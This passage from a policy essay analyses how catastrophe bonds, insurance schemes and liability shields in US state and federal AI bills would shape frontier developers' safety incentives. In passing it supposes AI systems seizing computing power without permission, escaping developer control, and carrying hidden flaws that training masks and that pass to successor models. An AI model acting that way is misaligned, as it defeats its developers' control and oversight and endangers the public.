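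A bond also has a public price, unlike most insurance policies. Suppose a developer's bond pays 12% a year. If investors want four to six times their expected loss on top of that loss, they expect to lose between 1.7% and 2.4% a year. If they want only twice the expected loss on top, as for some ordinary catastrophe bonds, they expect to lose 4%. The range is wide, but an outsider could still compare it with the developer's "low" rating and see if it suddenly rose.

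The bonds' price would also reflect risks unrelated to the developer's safety. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI companies' shares too, so investors would lose on both the bonds and their shares. About 44% of an S&P 500 index fund already depends on how well AI does, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they didn't want another AI investment or didn't understand the contract.

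The choice of event that triggers payment matters a great deal. Court judgments are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power without permission, would allow faster payment but might be the wrong thing to measure. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of bonds to pay for responses to pandemics. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few died in a second country. They paid out for the coronavirus only in April 2020, after it had spread to most of the world.

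The table applies the proposals to a single disaster in which one of six developers, with $50 billion of its own, causes $100 billion in losses. It shows how much money would come from sources other than that developer.

| Scheme | Money from elsewhere | Who loses it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate, with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | Members of the mutual | Whatever members agree to show it |
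| Price-Anderson at its present rates | About $1.3 billion | A private insurer, then the other developers | The insurer can make inspection a condition of cover |
| Terrorism-style support for a $2 billion policy, with a $200 million deductible | $2 billion | Taxpayers pay $1.44 billion, the insurer $560 million | The insurer can inspect, but has less reason to |
| Friedman's shared liability | $50 billion | The other developers | Only what the developer shows them |
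| Catastrophe bonds | Up to $500 million | Investors | A public index and audit results |

Only Friedman's scheme would come close to covering the loss, by taking an average of $10 billion from each competitor. Every other scheme would leave at least 48% of the damage unpaid.

### Disasters after which nobody pays

None of these schemes can make a developer pay for human extinction. Hunton observes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale. Markets can't price such harm either. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors who thought extinction more likely would have no financial reason to prefer one to the other. A prediction market would have the same defect, since nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction. A government fee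 would still work because the developer would pay it before release, but officials would have to estimate the risk without market prices.

Reti and Weil argue that their bonds would reduce the risk of extinction as well as the risk of the catastrophes they cover. As with near misses, Weil reasons that precautions against the smaller disasters also help prevent the larger ones. This is plausible for precautions such as better containment.

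The overlap disappears when the worst danger produces no smaller claims. Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents, as CBS News reports, that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Suppose a developer uses a model in this way, and the model has a hidden flaw that would become dangerous only in a much more capable successor. The developer can afford one of two precautions, each costing $10 million a year:

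- Closer monitoring of customers' agents would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 2% to 1%.
- A slow, independent search for hidden flaws, before each model helps to train the next, would cut the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%.

The monitoring would save the insurer $20 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount that covers the monitoring's cost. It would save nothing from the search, because extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. A developer that responded only to its premium would choose the monitoring, and the chance of extinction would stay at 0.2%.

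Insurance could even hide this danger. An insurer would lower the developer's premium if the developer trained its models to stop making the mistakes that lead to claims. If that training left the flaw that caused the mistakes, outsiders might still take the lower premium as evidence that the developer's next model was safe.

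## Liability shields for developers that meet a standard

A liability shield reduces what an AI developer owes its victims if the developer meets certain safety conditions, whereas compulsory insurance would make more money available to them. Supporters of shields hope that developers will accept outside checks in return. But if a certificate brings a shield, the developer also pays less when the certificate turns out to be wrong, so outsiders have less reason to believe it.

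### Four kinds of shield

Lawmakers can offer a certified developer four main kinds of protection:

1. Full immunity: victims can't recover damages at all, usually with an exception for harm that the developer caused intentionally or, in some versions, recklessly.
2. A cap on damages: victims can sue as before, but the developer owes nothing above a fixed amount.
3. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care: the court assumes that the developer was careful unless the claimant produces evidence that it wasn't.
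4. Compliance as evidence: the developer can show the court its certificate, and the judge or jury decides how much it proves.

The earlier release calculation shows how much incentive each option leaves. A developer gains $2 billion from a release that could do $100 billion in harm. It has $50 billion to lose and a 50% chance of having to pay. Suppose a presumption cuts that chance to 25%, and using the certificate as evidence cuts it to 45%.

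| Protection for a certified developer | It releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Compliance as evidence | 9% |
| Rebuttable presumption | 16% |
| Cap of $20 billion | 20% |
| Full immunity | Any risk |

Whether the cap or the presumption ranks higher depends on the details. A $30 billion cap would give a threshold of about 13%, which is better than the presumption's. A cap also preserves the incentive to prevent smaller accidents, while a presumption weakens it for accidents of every size.

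The table is based on the assumption that the developer can get its certificate no matter how dangerous its system is. A strict certifier would refuse the most dangerous systems, so the public depends more on the certifier as the shield gets stronger.

### What a shield can buy

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. A safety standard requires human review of the system's riskiest actions, which costs $60 million and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Better monitoring, which isn't in the standard, costs $10 million and cuts that chance by half a percentage point. Both measures reduce expected harm by more than they cost.

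Without a shield, the developer buys the monitoring, which saves it $25 million in expected damages. It doesn't buy the review, which would save it only $50 million. The next table shows what the developer buys if meeting the standard gives it a shield.

| Protection for meeting the standard | What the developer buys | Its cost, including expected damages | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monitoring | $85 million | 1.5% |
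| Compliance as evidence | Monitoring | $85 million | 1.5% |
| Rebuttable presumption | Review and monitoring | $82.5 million | 0.5% |
| Full immunity | Review | $60 million | 1% |

Here immunity makes the public safer, because the developer adopts an expensive precaution to get it, which the threat of damages hadn't led it to do. This is the best argument for shields, since a legislature that can't or won't make a safety standard compulsory can still offer developers immunity for meeting it.

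A shield can also make liability more predictable. A jury decides what was reasonable after an accident, when the danger looks obvious, and a developer that fears an unpredictable verdict may hold back a useful system. With a standard, the developer knows in advance what it has to do. Experts who supported California's SB 813 wrote that it would encourage adoption through "legal and regulatory clarity", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

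Weil objects that a shield narrows a developer's incentive from reducing risk by any worthwhile means to doing whatever earns the shield. For example, the developer would have bought the monitoring without a shield, but under full immunity the monitoring saves it no money. A certifier could add monitoring to the standard, but the developer will probably discover the next useful precaution first and would have no financial reason to mention it.

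The presumption gives the best result in this example because it rewards the developer for meeting the standard but leaves it enough liability to make monitoring worthwhile. But the margin is small. If the presumption cut the victims' chance of winning to 35% instead of 25%, the developer would save more by ignoring the standard. Lawmakers would be very unlikely to set the reward that precisely.

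Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making the review compulsory and leaving liability unchanged. The developer would then buy the monitoring as well, and the risk would fall to 0.5%. Shields therefore make most sense where lawmakers lack the votes or the legal power to impose a standard.

### Illinois and the certificate that a developer writes itself

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in property damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system's own conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

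To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and, on release, publish a report summarising its test results. It lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The bill required no outsider to approve any of this. The protocol had to describe the developer's risk thresholds, but the developer could set them at any level. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could presumably state that it wouldn't use any. It could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents. It needed no new documents for a model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model's abilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

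In Spence's theory of warranties, a promise is informative because it costs the seller of bad generators more than the seller of good ones. SB 3444 would have reversed this by giving the most dangerous developer the most to gain from certifying itself. With the figures used earlier, publishing the documents would have saved a developer $250 million in expected damages if it put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1%, and $1.5 billion if it put the chance at 6%. Since the documents cost little to write, every developer would have published them, and outsiders could have inferred nothing from their publication.

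The exception for recklessness would have helped a little, because a developer that knew a disaster was likely and hid this in its report would have risked losing its immunity. But recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so an overconfident founder who sincerely mistook a 20% risk for 4% would still have had immunity. The exception would have given developers another reason not to investigate risks.

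With the threshold at $1 billion, a careless developer whose agent destroyed $900 million of property would have owed the full amount, but one whose agent destroyed $1.1 billion would have owed nothing. To avoid paying in a case near the threshold, a developer would have had to argue that the damage was worse than the victims claimed.

The richest developers could now pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, so liability gives them an incentive to prevent one, and the bill would have removed that incentive. A defender of the bill could answer that liability does little to prevent the largest disasters anyway. That is true of a trillion-dollar loss, which no developer could pay for.

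Developers that already had a similar protocol could also qualify in two other ways. One was to accept the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI. Several leading developers had already signed the EU's code of practice, and the EU gives them no immunity from damages for doing so. The other was to agree to let a federal agency test their models and publish findings about released ones. This would have given outsiders better information, but signing the agreement was enough to qualify, so a developer would have kept the shield even after a bad test result.

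Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic opposed it. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on the bill. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then returned it on 22 May to the committee that assigns bills.

Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials would enforce the bill and that it gives private parties no new right to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Their support suggests large developers will sometimes accept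 outside audits without immunity in return.

### How California's shield became a rule of evidence

The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered nearly as much protection as the Illinois bill but required an independent certificate from a private certifier approved by the state's Attorney General. If an AI model or application had a valid certificate when the harm occurred, the defendant would have had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

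The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that the bill would have protected businesses using a certified system as well as its developer. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, her family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer. A business would do better not to look for problems, since evidence that it knew about them might help to prove intent. The certifier might lose its state approval, but the bill set no other penalty for it.

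The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, trade groups whose members the shield would have protected, both opposed the bill. The Chamber complained of vague criteria, and both objected that industry would have too little influence over the certifiers. Trade groups oppose many bills, but their opposition here is some evidence that immunity alone won't make developers welcome outside checks.

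By the committee's hearing in April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would probably have changed little, because someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. It might still have influenced jurors who learned that the law presumed the developer had been careful.

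By June 2026 the bill had lost the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed a much-changed version of SB 813, without the shield, on 9 September, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers can choose whether to use one.

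The new law's one direct effect on damages suits is to make an audit's use of a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is the weakest of the four protections, and courts could arguably have heard such evidence already. The Consumer Attorneys of California made that point in 2025 when they opposed the original shield. The law also provides that failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

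The clause mentions that an auditor performed an audit, not that the developer passed it, so a claimant might be able to use a bad audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness. That makes a voluntary audit more informative than the Illinois documents would have been, because a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to avoid being audited. But the reward for a good result is small, so careful developers may not bother with an audit. If few careful developers get audited, outsiders can't treat the lack of an audit as a warning.

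### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut will test a stronger reward for certification. Weil describes the certificates as helping companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. Under the pilot programme, which begins on 1 July 2027 according to BABL AI, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

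A university institute will evaluate the programme. It should be able to find out how many companies apply, what certification costs and how often the IVOs refuse to certify. It probably won't learn whether certified systems cause fewer disasters, because with only a handful of certifiers there will be too few serious accidents to compare. Compliance with a privacy law is also weak evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

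The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill introduced in July, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so it doesn't need a shield to attract them. The requirement would apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A licensed IVO would assess whether each developer's precautions are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a bad report to itself.

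An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophes. It could keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses, but also a reason to list every one it can think of in case one later causes a disaster.

The bill would also forbid developers from knowingly making false statements in the reports they publish with new models. The maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California, but each day a violation continues counts as another violation. In the earlier example of a false "low" rating with a 25% chance of proof, the expected penalty could reach about $91 million if the rating stayed up for a year, compared with $250,000 under California's SB 53.

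An earlier draft of the bill, released in June, gave the IVOs themselves a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A small testing firm might refuse to assess frontier models if one mistake could expose it to a $100 billion claim. But a firm that nobody can sue for a careless report risks only its licence and its reputation, and neither kept the credit-rating agencies honest. Capping the firm's liability at several times its fee would be a reasonable compromise. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

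Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out any shield from the administration. In House testimony in September, he warned against giving developers a "blank check on liability", FedScoop reports. A week later he told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He also complained that the developers were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to take over their liability.

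That misdescribes the narrow waiver that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed. It would protect safety talks between competitors from antitrust law, but it would not protect developers from victims' lawsuits. Bessent's complaint fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill much better. His refusal matters more for ordinary disasters than for extinction, the disaster he mentioned, because nobody could sue after extinction anyway.

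### What earlier shields achieved

Congress created a liability shield for security products after the attacks of September 2001, when companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their equipment failed to stop a terrorist. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review evidence that its product or service works. The first level of approval caps the company's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department tells it to carry. The second level adds a presumption that defeats victims' claims unless the company deceived the department in its application.

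The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security plans for sports stadiums, so the shield has persuaded companies to submit to a government review. It is much harder to tell whether the shield has made anyone safer, because terrorist attacks on protected sites are rare. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, which killed 60 people. In 2018 MGM Resorts, which owned the site, sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that it owed them nothing because its security contractor held an approval. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

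The SAFETY Act has two advantages over the Illinois bill. A government department reviews the evidence, and the required insurance leaves victims some money to claim. The products it covers are also easier to evaluate than AI models, since officials can test, for example, whether a scanner detects explosives.

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is closer to a shield for self-certification. A business that suffers a data breach has a complete defence against negligence claims if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the federal standards agency's. Nobody has to approve the programme in advance, but the business has to prove in court that it followed standards written by others, which is much harder than publishing its own protocol.

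The law seems to have had little effect. Few, if any, published rulings have been decided by the defence, although breaches are common. One likely reason is that a business has to hand over its security records and hire experts to prove it complied. By then it has paid many of the costs it hoped to avoid. Many breach suits also end early, because the parties settle or the claimants can't show a loss. A shield that developers can use only after a long trial would do little to persuade them to join a safety scheme.

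Vaccines are the best evidence that a shield can be worth having. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming it had caused brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund. A vaccine tax now finances it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Those who reject the fund's decision can still sue over some failures, such as a badly made batch, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't sue over a vaccine's design. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion, and manufacturers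 kept supplying the vaccines.

Vaccines also continued to improve. A whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a new rotavirus vaccine about a year after its approval, when reports to a national system linked it to a bowel disorder in infants. These successes owed much to the regulators who license each vaccine and to the reporting system, which the government set up under the same law. Without these safeguards, the shield could have left parents to rely solely on the manufacturer's word that a vaccine was safe.

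Frontier AI has no comparable licensing system. Vaccine makers received liability protection because they were abandoning a product that the public needed, and AI developers are not doing the same. Anthropic's warnings about liability didn't deter investors from its share offering.

US law gives medical devices a stronger liability shield when they pass a stricter review. The riskiest new devices need full approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which once spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each application. It spent about 20 hours on each device that qualified for a simpler process because it resembled an earlier one. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that full approval blocks most claims that a device's design or warnings were inadequate. The simpler process generally gives no such protection.

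But manufacturers can change a fully approved device by filing a supplement, often without a new clinical trial, and keep the protection. Researchers led by Benjamin Rome counted 77 original approvals for implanted heart devices between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements. Through one supplement, the agency approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, without a trial in patients. Some of the wires broke, giving patients painful shocks or failing to deliver a shock they needed. Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000.

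A federal judge dismissed the patients' suits because of *Riegel*, though Medtronic later agreed to settle for $268 million. The Illinois bill would have created the same gap by exempting models that the developer considered similar to an earlier one. The gap would have appeared sooner in AI, where a developer can release three models in three months.

The *Riegel* ruling also matters for the FRONTIER Act. The 1976 law on medical devices barred states from imposing safety "requirements" that differed from the federal ones, but didn't explicitly mention damages suits. The Supreme Court decided that a jury's verdict can also impose a requirement. BillTrack50 summarises the FRONTIER Act as overriding state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while preserving state powers in areas such as consumer protection. That override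 is narrower than the one in the device law, but a developer that had passed its federal assessment could still argue that a verdict for inadequate testing or disclosure imposed such an obligation. If a court agreed, the developer would gain a liability shield without having to ask for one. Congress could prevent this by stating in the Act that it doesn't affect damages suits.
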